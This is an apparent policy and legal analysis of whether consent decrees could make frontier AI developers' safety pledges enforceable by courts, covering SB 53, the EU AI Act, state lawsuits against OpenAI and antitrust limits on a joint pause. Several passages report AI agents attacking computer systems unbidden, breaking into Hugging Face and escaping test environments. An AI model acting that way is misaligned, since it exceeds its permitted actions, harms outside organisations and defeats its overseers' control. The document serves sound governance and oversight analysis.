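# Consent decrees for frontier AI safety commitments, and the limits of enforcement on complaint

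## What a consent decree is, and what AI developers have promised

A consent decree is a lawsuit settlement that a judge enters as a court order. The two sides negotiate the terms, and the judge reviews and signs them. If the defendant later breaks the terms, the judge can hold it in contempt for disobeying a court order and impose fines or other sanctions. US government agencies have settled cases this way for more than a century, with companies ranging from an elevator manufacturer to a social media app.

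Frontier AI developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability, have made many public promises about safety since 2023. Few of those promises can be enforced in court. A consent decree could change that. It is less clear whether a decree would also change what a developer does, which depends largely on how the judge learns of violations. Ordinarily the judge waits until a party complains. The decree can instead be written from the start to require reports on fixed dates, an independent monitor inside the company, or penalties that apply without a new request to the court.

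### How a decree works

*Explaining consent decree* (Rijo, 2026) uses the case of Musical.ly, the app that became TikTok, as a model. The case has most of the usual parts of a consent decree. The United States sued the company over children's privacy on February 27, 2019. The two sides had already negotiated a 17-page proposed order, which was filed with the complaint, and the judge entered it a month later. The order barred further breaches of the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act. It required the company to delete data from the accounts of children under 13, pay a civil penalty of $5.7 million and keep compliance records for ten years. The government could demand sworn reports and interview staff. The court kept jurisdiction, meaning it could enforce the order later without a new case to re-establish the company's duties.

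Both sides have reasons to agree to a consent decree. The government gets enforceable duties quickly and runs no risk of losing at trial. The defendant avoids years of litigation and usually admits nothing. It also avoids findings of fact, which can matter more than the penalty. In antitrust law, for example, section 5 of the Clayton Act lets private plaintiffs use a judgment that the government won at trial as evidence against the same defendant, but it exempts consent judgments entered before any witness has testified. A company that expects private lawsuits to follow the government's therefore has a strong reason to settle early.

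A judge reviews the proposed decree, but the review is limited. When the Justice Department settles an antitrust case, the Tunney Act of 1974 requires the government to publish the proposed decree at least 60 days before it takes effect, explain its likely effect on competition and answer public comments. The judge then decides whether the settlement falls within the reaches of the public interest, which is a much easier standard to meet than being the best settlement available.

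For AI, the most important part of a consent decree is what happens after a breach. In August 2024 the government filed a new complaint alleging that TikTok had violated the record-keeping duties of the 2019 order. The government was the decree plaintiff, meaning the party that had sued and obtained the order, and the court had no part in detecting the alleged violation. Under this arrangement, called enforcement on complaint, the judge does not act until a party reports a violation and asks for action.

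Consent decrees are old and common. The Justice Department obtained its first antitrust consent decree in 1906, against the Otis Elevator Company, according to a history by Douglas Ginsburg and Joshua Wright that Rijo cites. By the 1950s, 87% of the department's civil antitrust cases ended in a decree, and by the 1980s, 97% did. These percentages are evidence that the government and large companies find decrees convenient, but not that decrees work, since a decree that a defendant ignored for ten years counts the same as one it obeyed.

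### Pledges, contracts, agency orders and statutes

A developer can bind itself, or be bound, in several other ways. These differ mainly in who can enforce them and what the enforcer has to do.

| Instrument | Who can enforce it | How |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pledge | Nobody directly | Public criticism, or a lawsuit if the pledge misled someone |
| Private contract | The parties to it | A lawsuit for breach, usually for money |
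| Administrative consent order | The agency that issued it, or the Justice Department on its behalf | A lawsuit for civil penalties |
| Statute | The officials whom the legislature names, and sometimes private persons | Fines or lawsuits against any company that the statute covers |
| Consent decree | The decree plaintiff | A request to the judge who entered the decree to find contempt |

A contract is a poor way to make a safety pledge binding, because the people a dangerous model would harm are not parties to it. Those who are parties may not have suffered a loss that a court can put a dollar value on. If a developer locks out an evaluator it had promised to let in, for example, the evaluator loses almost no money. Even a contract that settles a lawsuit can be hard to enforce if the judge never makes it part of an order. The Supreme Court held in *Kokkonen v. Guardian Life* (1994) that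 a federal court has no automatic power to enforce such a settlement, so the injured party may have to file a new suit for breach of contract.

Administrative consent orders are more similar to consent decrees, and the press often calls them that. They usually come from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection and competition agency. The FTC accepts an agreement with a company, publishes it for 30 days of comment and then makes it final, without a judge. A company that breaks a final order faces penalties of up to $53,088 per violation, as Rijo reports. These penalties are a major reason for using orders, because the FTC usually cannot obtain a civil penalty for a first act of deception. In October 2011, Google accepted an order over its social network Google Buzz that required 20 years of privacy audits. Ten months later it agreed to pay $22.5 million for breaching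 that order by placing advertising cookies on Safari browsers. Facebook paid $5 billion for violating a 2012 order. The FTC can also sue in court and settle there, which produces a true consent decree signed by a judge.

Unlike all of these, a statute needs nobody's agreement. It applies to every competitor at once, including developers that would never have signed anything. A decree binds only the company that consented to it, not its rivals. Rijo points out that in a concentrated market one order can still change practice for a large share of the business, and frontier AI is highly concentrated.

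### What the developers promised

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made the first broad set of promises, which the Biden administration had negotiated. Eight more companies joined in September. The companies promised to have people inside and outside the company attack their models on purpose to find out what harm they can do, a practice called red-teaming. They also promised to share information about risks with one another and with governments, and to protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft.

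These promises are limited in scope and duration. In the September text, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), any commitment that mentions particular models applies only to generative models more powerful overall than the company's most advanced model at the time. The companies also stated that they intended the commitments to last until regulations covering substantially the same issues came into force. It is unclear whether a state statute would count as such a regulation, and therefore whether the commitments are still in effect.

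Companies made stronger promises at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, where sixteen of them signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Four others joined later. Each agreed to publish a safety framework, a policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them. Each also agreed to set thresholds at which a model's severe risks would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risks below them. Taken at face value, that last promise is as demanding as anything a regulator has asked for, but each company sets its own thresholds and judges for itself whether a model has crossed one.

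Some frameworks were older than the summit. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, listed twelve companies with published policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The early versions contain promises of quite different kinds:

- Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, of September 2023, committed the company to pause the scaling of its models, or delay their release, whenever its safety procedures fell behind.
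- OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, of December 2023, allowed the release only of models whose risk, after safeguards, scored "medium" or lower on the company's own scale.
- Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, of May 2024, set the aim of testing models at every sixfold increase in effective compute (training computation, adjusted for better algorithms) and after every three months of fine-tuning progress.

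Of the three, Google DeepMind's is the easiest for an outsider to check because it contains numbers, but it is also the weakest in form because the company only described an aim. Anthropic's is the most consequential and the hardest to check. The companies have since rewritten all three documents. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), charges that all three leading developers have, within two years, retreated from their safety commitments or found ways around them, with no outside standard to stop them.

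Laws now cover some of what developers have promised. California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, comply with it and report critical safety incidents to the state. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, takes effect on January 1, 2027. It sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, whereas California and the European Union's code of practice vary their deadlines by severity, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks and to report serious incidents. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine them up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.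 Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, bringing the total to three states as of August (ARI 2026).

SB 53 narrows the case for a decree, because a large developer that violates its own framework already breaks California law. But the company writes the framework and may change it, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons. ARI complains more generally that no existing law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate to the risks. A decree might not fix that either, because the company must also agree to its terms, but the company could no longer change those terms on its own.

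### Why the question became urgent in 2026

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies published a statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They included Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. The signatories worried that companies might soon automate AI research itself, and that capabilities could then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools that a deliberate slowdown would need, though they did not ask for a slowdown itself. Their reasons were that such tools did not exist and that each company was under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

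By September the leaders of the companies were asking for the slowdown. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, gave two reasons (Amodei, 2026). The first was that progress had sped up drastically since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its next generation. The second was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. The damage was minimal, but Amodei worried that in six to twelve months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He noted that milder incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

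His plan had three steps, and a court could help much more with some than with others. In the first, each developer gives a team of outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access so that they can verify whether the company keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic committed to this immediately, without waiting for others. In the second, companies in democratic countries agree on common standards and on limits to the rate of progress. In the third, governments, including authoritarian ones, coordinate with each other. One company can carry out the first step alone. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reported that the evaluators would have offices, access badges and company laptops, and a judge could easily check whether the company had provided them. A court would have more trouble with a limit on the rate of progress, because somebody would first have to define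 progress, and because a company that accepted the limit alone would lose ground to the rest.

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, called the evaluator proposal a great idea and said his company would do the same. Elon Musk also said that development needed to slow. That same week, OpenAI disclosed that it had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks (Yildirim, *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount*, 2026). Such cooperation carries legal risk, and subscribers soon sued (Scripps News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026).

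The federal government responded with another pledge, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on September 29. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the accord's four layers of control. Developers should monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and ensure that the models do not hack other systems in unintended ways. An internal team should check that this monitoring works, and an independent outside auditor should check it again. An independent committee of the board should receive the reports and make sure the company fixes the problems found.

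The accord is more serious in design than the 2023 commitments because it includes people whose job is to look for failures. But they all report inside the company, and the accord creates no new legal duty. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reported that Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the industry's self-policing, while Amodei, who had signed it, told reporters that it was only a start. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, objected that the companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. The objection is fair, because even when an auditor reports that a control works as intended, the developer decides what was intended.

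The government does have rougher means of control. In June 2026 it in effect limited how Anthropic could deploy its Mythos-class models, and it asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 for a time. ARI describes this as a de facto licensing scheme and says the criteria for intervening are unspecified. So nobody can enforce developers' promises, yet the government can restrict their models under unpublished rules. A decree would at least have written terms and a judge the company could also turn to if the government overreached.

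### Who has proposed a decree

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a proposal to put frontier safety commitments into a consent decree. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have each published a blueprint for federal legislation instead. In November, Amodei (2026) proposed five principles for a statute in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement (AI systems building their own successors), and a managed pace for the frontier as a whole. Anthropic has begun to work with embedded evaluators and has taken other first steps, which Amodei hopes to "formalize over time" through legislation. A consent decree would be another way to formalize them, and it would not need a vote in Congress.

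Antitrust lawyers have come nearest to the subject, by considering what AI developers may agree to do together. For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a panel of experts whether competitors that agree to slow down for safety's sake need protection from antitrust law. Most opposed a formal exemption, and many wanted guidance, for instance through business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it currently intends to challenge a plan. None of the published answers proposes a decree that would require an individual company to act, though one expert argued that the developers' incentives had already failed and that the right policy was regulation in advance.

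In another answer in the same collection, an expert argued that weighing a loss of competition against a gain in safety is beyond the antitrust agencies' remit and expertise, and that Supreme Court precedent may forbid it. The expert was writing about excusing agreements between companies, but a safety decree that grew out of an antitrust case would raise a similar problem, because the agency would have to supervise promises about model testing that have little to do with competition.

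A consent decree for AI safety commitments is best treated as a design that nobody has tried. A developer that means to keep its promises gains from being unable to withdraw them, because customers, rivals and governments can rely on such promises and have learned to discount others. But both sides must agree to a decree, and a developer with no reason to fear a trial has little reason to accept terms that hurt. The pressure has to come from a lawsuit with a legal claim that a court would take seriously.

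## Finding a lawsuit that can support a decree

A developer that wants to bind itself cannot just ask a judge to sign its safety framework as a consent decree. Federal courts decide only real disputes between opposing parties, and they dismiss cases that the defendant has arranged. In *United States v. Johnson* (1943), the Supreme Court threw out a suit that a landlord had asked his tenant to bring. The tenant had never met the lawyer who represented him. Two sides with a real dispute may still agree on terms before anyone files a complaint, as the government and Musical.ly did.

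### What a decree may contain

The main rule comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Firefighters v. Cleveland* (1986), which lawyers usually call *Local No. 93*. Black and Hispanic firefighters had sued Cleveland over discrimination in promotions, and the city agreed to a decree that set aside some promotions for minority candidates. The firefighters' union, Local 93, objected, citing a civil rights statute that barred courts from ordering promotions for people who were not themselves victims of discrimination, but the Court upheld the decree.

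Its opinion set three conditions. A decree must resolve a dispute within the court's jurisdiction, fall within the general scope of the case made in the pleadings, and further the objectives of the law underlying the complaint. Such a decree may go further than the judge could have ordered after a trial, because its duties come from the parties' agreement and not from the statute, but the parties cannot agree to break the law.

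Justice White, in dissent, found this untenable. An employer that went to trial could lose only if somebody proved discrimination, he wrote, so a court should not order by consent what it could not order after a contested case. The majority's view makes a decree worth considering for AI safety, because hardly any existing law would let a judge order a developer to test its models for dangerous capabilities, but a developer can consent to such testing if the subject of the lawsuit is closely enough related to it.

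How closely a decree's terms must relate to the complaint and the statute is a matter of judgement. If a state sued a developer for lying about its tests for biological-weapons capabilities, a decree could require the tests, and probably an outside check on them, because both would make the company's claims true. The same terms would look out of place in a copyright suit, where neither the complaint nor the statute concerns weapons.

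### Claims that a developer deceived the public

Deception claims suit safety pledges best because the pledge itself is evidence. Under the Federal Trade Commission Act, a statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. For more than two decades, the FTC has treated a company's failure to follow its own published privacy policy as deception, and a safety framework is also a published policy.

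The weak point of a deception suit is whether the promise matters to consumers. Few people choose a chatbot because of its developer's thresholds for biological risk, though a bank or a government agency might. Deception law also gives companies a reason to promise less. A developer that fears a suit can rewrite a firm commitment as an aspiration, which is harder to challenge as deceptive.

The FTC may not want to bring these cases now. In December 2025 it set aside its 2024 order against Rytr, an AI writing service, citing the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. The FTC didn't need a judge's approval because the order was an administrative consent order. A later administration that wanted to drop a court-entered decree would have to persuade the court.

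State attorneys general are more active. On October 14, 2026, eight of them sued OpenAI, each in their own state's courts. As Bernard and Hendrix explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), the main charge is that the company made unfounded claims of safety. The states cite, for example, an unfulfilled pledge to devote more computing power to safety research. They also allege that OpenAI rushed from one model release to the next with too little testing, despite warnings from whistleblowers.

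Most of the harms in these complaints involve ordinary chatbot use, such as encouragement of suicide or violence, dangerous medical advice and the collection of children's data. But the complaints also cite OpenAI's admissions about the Hugging Face incident, in which its models broke into a platform for sharing AI models, and Iowa brings a separate count over the company's testing of autonomous agents. That count is the best opening for a safety decree so far. A settlement of the Iowa case could include terms on how OpenAI contains and tests its agents, and it would be hard to object that those terms fell outside the pleadings. *Local No. 93* governs federal courts, so an Iowa judge would apply Iowa law on consent judgments, but a close link between complaint and remedy would help there too.

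Florida sued OpenAI in June, and on September 28 its attorney general asked the court to bar the company and Sam Altman from developing AI models without third-party guardrails, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*. The attorney general argued that OpenAI cannot properly regulate its own technology, according to *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* (Walker and Lotz, 2026). A judge may well hesitate to stop a company's research because of a suit about harm to young users. Even so, the state can offer in settlement talks to drop the request if OpenAI accepts outside testing.

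### The Meta judgment

No court appears to have entered a decree that binds a frontier AI developer to safety commitments about its models. The best-known settlement with such a developer concerned copyright. In September 2025, a federal judge gave preliminary approval to Anthropic's $1.5 billion agreement with authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. Anthropic agreed to pay about $3,000 per book and destroy the pirated files.

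A much closer model is the consent judgment that a federal judge in California entered against Meta on August 26, 2026. Meta develops AI models, but this case was about Facebook and Instagram. The states sued in October 2023 under their consumer protection statutes and the federal children's privacy law, alleging that Meta hooked young people on its apps and misled the public about the risks. The two sides negotiated for more than two years and settled only after the trial began, according to PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026). Meta denied all liability.

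The terms go far beyond a ban on misleading statements. Meta must limit teenagers to two hours a day by default, lock them out from midnight to 6 a.m. and hide the number of likes. It must also meet numerical error limits when it estimates users' ages, and it will pay between $12.2 billion and $17.2 billion. According to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026), an independent auditor with access to Meta's data, systems and staff will report to a committee of state attorneys general and publish summaries. Most of the duties last ten years.

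A court that found Meta liable for deception would probably not have designed a two-hour limit with an exception for long videos. Meta agreed to one because it was already on trial and facing dozens of states. OpenAI faces similar claims in nine state courts, but fewer states are suing it and no trial is under way. The attorneys general sued Meta over harm to children and obtained protections for children. Unless the states suing OpenAI press the agent allegations, a settlement could likewise consist of age checks and parental controls and leave out dangerous capabilities.

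### State AI laws and charity law

California's SB 53 offers a more direct claim, because it requires large developers to follow their own safety frameworks. It also forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risks, so the state would not have to show that the statements mattered to consumers. Only the attorney general can sue, and the statute names a civil penalty that is small for companies of this size but does not mention an order to improve testing. Under the reasoning in *Local No. 93*, the parties could settle a penalty case with a decree that requires better testing, even if the judge could have imposed only a fine. They could also agree that the company may not weaken its framework without the court's permission.

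A case of this kind needs a violation, and a cautiously written framework is hard to violate. New York's RAISE Act cannot support a suit yet because it has not taken effect.

Among the leading developers, charity law applies only to OpenAI, which began as a non-profit. State attorneys general supervise the use of charitable assets, so when OpenAI wanted to restructure, it needed to satisfy those of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it is based. Both finished their reviews in October 2025 without suing. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) describes a year and a half of investigation and negotiation, which produced concessions on the use of charitable assets and on putting safety first.

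Some of these concessions are strong. OpenAI agreed that the directors of its for-profit company would consider only its mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when deciding safety and security questions. A safety committee of the non-profit can require the company to halt a model's release even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. OpenAI also promised the attorneys general advance notice of major governance changes.

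But these memoranda are agreements with two state officials, and no judge entered them as orders. If OpenAI ignored its safety committee, an attorney general would first have to sue, prove a breach of the agreement or of charity law, and win an order. Only a violation of that order could be contempt. With a decree, the state could start by asking the court to hold OpenAI in contempt.

A charity suit would nevertheless satisfy the third condition of *Local No. 93* better than most suits would. The objective of charity law is to keep charitable assets to their purpose, and OpenAI's stated purpose is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. Terms on testing and release would plainly further that objective. But the attorneys general had their greatest leverage before the restructuring, and they used it to obtain the memoranda.

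### Private lawsuits

People who say that a chatbot injured them or a relative have also sued. Bernard and Hendrix report that Tech Justice Law, an advocacy organisation, filed four such cases against OpenAI in San Francisco in October 2026, after a dozen earlier ones. These suits can win compensation and uncover internal documents, but they are less suited to producing a safety decree. An injured person usually wants money and an end to the case, and private settlements don't normally impose duties that a court supervises for years. A suit over one person's death also doesn't put a developer's tests for cyberattack capabilities in dispute.

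The bankruptcy of Character Technologies, the company behind the chatbot service Character.AI, shows that a company's voluntary changes may not last. After a wrongful death suit in 2024 and several state investigations, the company restricted minors' access to some features. In October 2026, a coalition of 40 attorneys general warned the bankruptcy court that these measures were voluntary and that a buyer could reverse them, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). A decree can guard against this by forbidding the company to sell the business unless the buyer accepts the same duties.

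Another private suit, *Buist v. Anthropic*, pushes in the opposite direction. Filed on September 18, 2026, it accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of agreeing to slow down the improvement of competing products. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the four consumers who sued have no leaked emails or confidential witnesses and rely almost entirely on executives' public statements. Dario Amodei wrote that some safety conversations would need an antitrust waiver. Two days later, Altman said OpenAI would not wait for one, and the next day OpenAI confirmed that its work with Anthropic and Google had already begun. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's request for a waiver as proof that the companies knew the risk. They want triple damages and an injunction, and they do not allege that the safety concerns are fake.

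*Buist* is a poor basis for a safety decree. Antitrust law protects competition, and a settlement that committed four rivals to careful, slower development would impose what the plaintiffs sued to stop. A judge would also question why the defendants favored it. The case could more plausibly produce a decree that lists what the companies may do together, such as sharing information about security flaws and dangerous test results, and what they may not, such as agreeing on release dates. That decree would remove some legal uncertainty and permit safety work, but it would not require any.

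### How closely a judge reviews the deal

Judges check proposed decrees but seldom rewrite them. The leading decision on ordinary government settlements is *SEC v. Citigroup* (2014), in which a federal appeals court held that a trial judge was wrong to require established facts before approving a settlement. The court said a judge should ask whether the decree is lawful, whether its terms are clear, whether it resolves the claims in the complaint, and whether it is tainted by collusion or corruption. The judge in the Meta case signed a settlement worth billions of dollars on the day the parties submitted it, though she had supervised the litigation for years.

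The Tunney Act requires the notice and public comments described earlier only when the Justice Department settles a civil antitrust case, not when the FTC, a state or a private plaintiff does. Since 2004 it has required the judge to consider, among other things, the effect on competition, the provisions for enforcement and the likely results of other remedies. Courts still defer heavily to the government. In 1995 a trial judge rejected the department's first decree with Microsoft as too narrow, and the appeals court in Washington reversed him. It held that a judge may not reach beyond the complaint to examine claims the government chose not to make, unless the complaint is so narrow that it makes a mockery of judicial power.

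If the department sued an AI developer over exclusive contracts for computer chips, for example, the judge could therefore not require safety testing as a condition of approval. Public comments about catastrophic risk would have little effect. The negotiators would have to propose any safety terms themselves and explain how those terms would help competition.

The settlement between the department and Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) tested how far this deference goes. In January 2025 the department sued to stop HPE from buying Juniper Networks, a rival maker of wireless networking equipment, for $14 billion. It settled in June, days before trial. HPE agreed to sell a line of products for small businesses and to license some of Juniper's software, and it completed the purchase within a week, long before the Tunney Act review could end. The department then fired Roger Alford, a senior antitrust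 official, who publicly accused lobbyists of corrupting the process. In November the judge took the unusual step of letting a group of state attorneys general join the case to challenge the settlement. By then HPE had owned Juniper for more than four months. The episode suggests that a determined judge can investigate a suspicious settlement, but that the review may come too late to change what the company does.

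### Rivals, and the problem with a joint pause

Even a well-made decree binds only those who consent to it. The U.S. Supreme Court said in *Local No. 93* that a court may not impose duties on a party that did not agree to them, and that only the parties to a decree can be in contempt of it. The union in that case could not block Cleveland's settlement, but the settlement required nothing of the union. Similarly, if OpenAI agreed in a decree to delay risky models, its competitors could still release theirs.

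The Meta judgment offers a partial answer by imposing stricter terms if Snap, TikTok and YouTube all come under comparable duties, whether through agreements with the states, legislation, or voluntary adoption certified by an auditor. Meta's night-time block would then run from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. The states can also collect another $5 billion if the rivals accept the time limits and large enough payments of their own. The arrangement gave Meta an incentive to recruit its rivals, and it published an open letter urging them to join. An AI developer could accept a similar decree, with basic testing duties from the first day and limits on the pace of development only once its main competitors are also bound.

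It would be simpler for the developers to promise a pause together, but antitrust law is an obstacle. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, starts from section 1 of the Sherman Act, which forbids agreements in restraint of trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by weighing their benefits against their harms, but they condemn a few kinds, such as agreements to limit output, without hearing any justification. Felstead points out that a joint pause looks much like an agreement to limit output, since rivals would be promising one another to hold back new models.

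The legal risk of a pause depends on its design. Felstead discusses a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities stops work on it, other developers stop work on similar models, and everyone resumes when the problem is fixed. If each company decides for itself whether to stop, there is no agreement and little legal risk, but little reason to expect the others to follow. A formal contract to pause carries the most risk. A middle version, in which each company contracts separately with the same auditor, is easier to defend, though one company's failed test would still restrict another company's output. Verification and penalties for cheating make a pause more credible but make it easier for a plaintiff to prove an agreement.

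Courts may not accept safety as a defense to an antitrust claim. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court refused to consider engineers' argument that their ban on competitive bidding was justified because price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. Felstead concedes that a court might be more lenient toward a pause in AI development, because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who never bought the product. But lawyers who approved a pause would still be advising their company to risk years of litigation, triple damages, and state lawsuits that federal officials cannot stop.

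He thinks the cleanest solution is an act of Congress, since companies that obey a legal mandate are not conspiring. A consent decree would not give the same protection, though it resembles a mandate. Under *Local No. 93*, the duties in a decree come from the parties' agreement, so a plaintiff could describe a joint decree as a pact between competitors that a judge had signed. Consumers who were not parties to the decree could still sue.

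Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026), in *Any State Can Make AI Safety Cooperation Legal*, propose another solution, which is for a state to authorise the cooperation. Federal antitrust law does not apply to private conduct that a state has clearly chosen to permit as its own policy and actively supervises. In *FTC v. Ticor Title* (1992), companies had set joint prices that took effect unless state officials objected, and the Supreme Court held that the power to object was not enough supervision. Officials must actually review the substance of what the companies decide, and must be able to veto or change it.

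This is a serious difficulty for enforcement on complaint, because a judge who hears nothing until a party alleges a violation is much like an official who may object but never looks. In *Patrick v. Burget* (1988) the Court considered whether review by Oregon's courts counted as active supervision of doctors who had pushed out a competitor. It found that review too limited, and left open whether any judicial review could suffice. A further problem is that a federal judge is not a state official. A state that wanted to protect a joint pause would do better to pass a statute and give an agency the job of approving each decision to stop or resume work.

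The companies might also have a defence based on their right to petition governments. In 1998 the large tobacco companies settled with 46 states on terms that, a competitor alleged, protected their market shares. When a cigarette wholesaler sued, a federal appeals court held in *A.D. Bedell v. Philip Morris* (2001) that the states did not supervise the companies' prices closely enough for the authorisation defence. It still dismissed the suit, because settling with governments was a form of petitioning them. AI developers could make the same argument about a joint decree with several states. Relying on it would be risky, as other courts need not agree, but the ruling suggests that a joint decree is not hopeless.

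### Binding commitments in the European Union

The European Union's AI Act allows a company's safety commitments to be made binding without a lawsuit. Under Article 93, the European Commission can require the provider of a general-purpose AI model to comply with its duties, reduce a serious systemic risk, or restrict or withdraw the model. Before it does so, its AI Office may open a "structured dialogue" with the company. If, during that dialogue, the company offers commitments to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission may make them binding by decision and declare that it has no further grounds for action, according to the Commission's *Article 93* page.

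*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) compares this to EU competition law, where companies often offer commitments to end an investigation without a formal finding that they broke the rules. The bargain resembles a consent decree. But the Commission does not need to fit safety terms into a law about deception or competition, because the AI Act addresses systemic risk directly. The Commission can also demand documents and evaluate a model, including its source code, without waiting for a complaint.

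The penalty for breaking a commitment is less certain than contempt. EU competition law expressly allows fines for breaching a binding commitment, but the AI Act's list of punishable conduct does not include such a breach. The Commission would probably have to argue that the breach also violated another duty under the Act. It also has few staff for this work. Christoph cites a recommendation that the staff supervising general-purpose models grow to at least 160 by 2030.

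The first test of these powers concerns the same incidents as the American complaints. In October 2026 the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about AI agents that had escaped from test environments and attacked other organisations (Euronews, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). By December 6 it was preparing formal investigations but had not opened them. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reported that proceedings could begin that month or slip to January, and that the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies. An implementing regulation published on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, allows the Commission to investigate and request measures before formal proceedings open.

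The Commission has announced no commitments from either company, and the companies have an argument for offering none, since the AI Act exempts research and both incidents happened during testing. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, found lawyers divided over whether the Act reaches such incidents. Stanciuc reports that people familiar with the case think the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. If that view prevails, the Commission could seek commitments on how developers contain unreleased models. Otherwise, it will have much less leverage over the stage of development at which these agents escaped.

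## Writing safety promises as terms a court can enforce

A court probably could not enforce a consent decree that ordered a developer to follow its own safety framework, although this would be the quickest decree to draft when a state and a developer settle a lawsuit. Frameworks are policy documents full of aims and judgements, but a judge can punish a company only for disobeying an order clear enough that the company knew what it had to do.

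### Why vague orders fail

Rule 65(d) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires every injunction (a court order to do something or stop doing it) to state its terms specifically. The order must also describe the required or forbidden acts in reasonable detail, without referring to the complaint or another document. In *Abbott Laboratories v. Unlimited Beverages, Inc.*, Judge Barkett (2000) applied the rule to a consent judgment and asked whether an ordinary person could tell from the order exactly what it prohibited.

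Orders that sound clear can fail this test. In *Myers v. Stephen F. Austin State University* (2025), a trial judge ordered a Texas university to "preserve" its women's beach volleyball, bowling and golf teams during a discrimination suit. The Fifth Circuit threw the order out. The university had already dropped the bowling team, and the order did not say whether the university had to hire a new coach, by what date, or how many competitions it had to enter. A developer's promise to "maintain" its red-teaming or "continue" outside testing has the same gaps.

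An order to comply with some other document is worse. In *International Longshoremen's Association v. Philadelphia Marine Trade Association* (1967), a judge ordered a dockworkers' union "to comply with and to abide by" an arbitrator's award. The union's lawyer asked what that required and got no answer, and the union and its officers later faced contempt proceedings. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed the contempt judgment because nobody could tell what the order commanded. An order telling an AI developer to comply with its safety framework would have the same form.

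The Fourth Circuit's *Scott v. Clarke* (2021) shows how easily the parties can get this wrong. Virginia prison officials had signed a 28-page settlement on medical care for women prisoners, which said it could be enforced by contempt. The judge's order approved the settlement but did not contain its terms. When a monitor reported that the officials were not complying, the court could enforce the settlement only as a contract. A decree therefore has to set out the developer's duties in the order itself. Ordering the developer to obey SB 53 would not help much either, since courts dislike orders that only repeat the law. In 2017, the Eleventh Circuit set aside an order that told a city to comply with the Constitution.

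### What LabMD means for "acceptable" risk

The most important decision for safety promises is the Eleventh Circuit's *LabMD v. FTC* (2018). LabMD was a cancer-testing laboratory. A music-sharing program installed on its billing manager's computer exposed a file with the personal information of about 9,300 people. The FTC ordered LabMD to run a security programme "reasonably designed" to protect such information, and the company asked the court to set the order aside.

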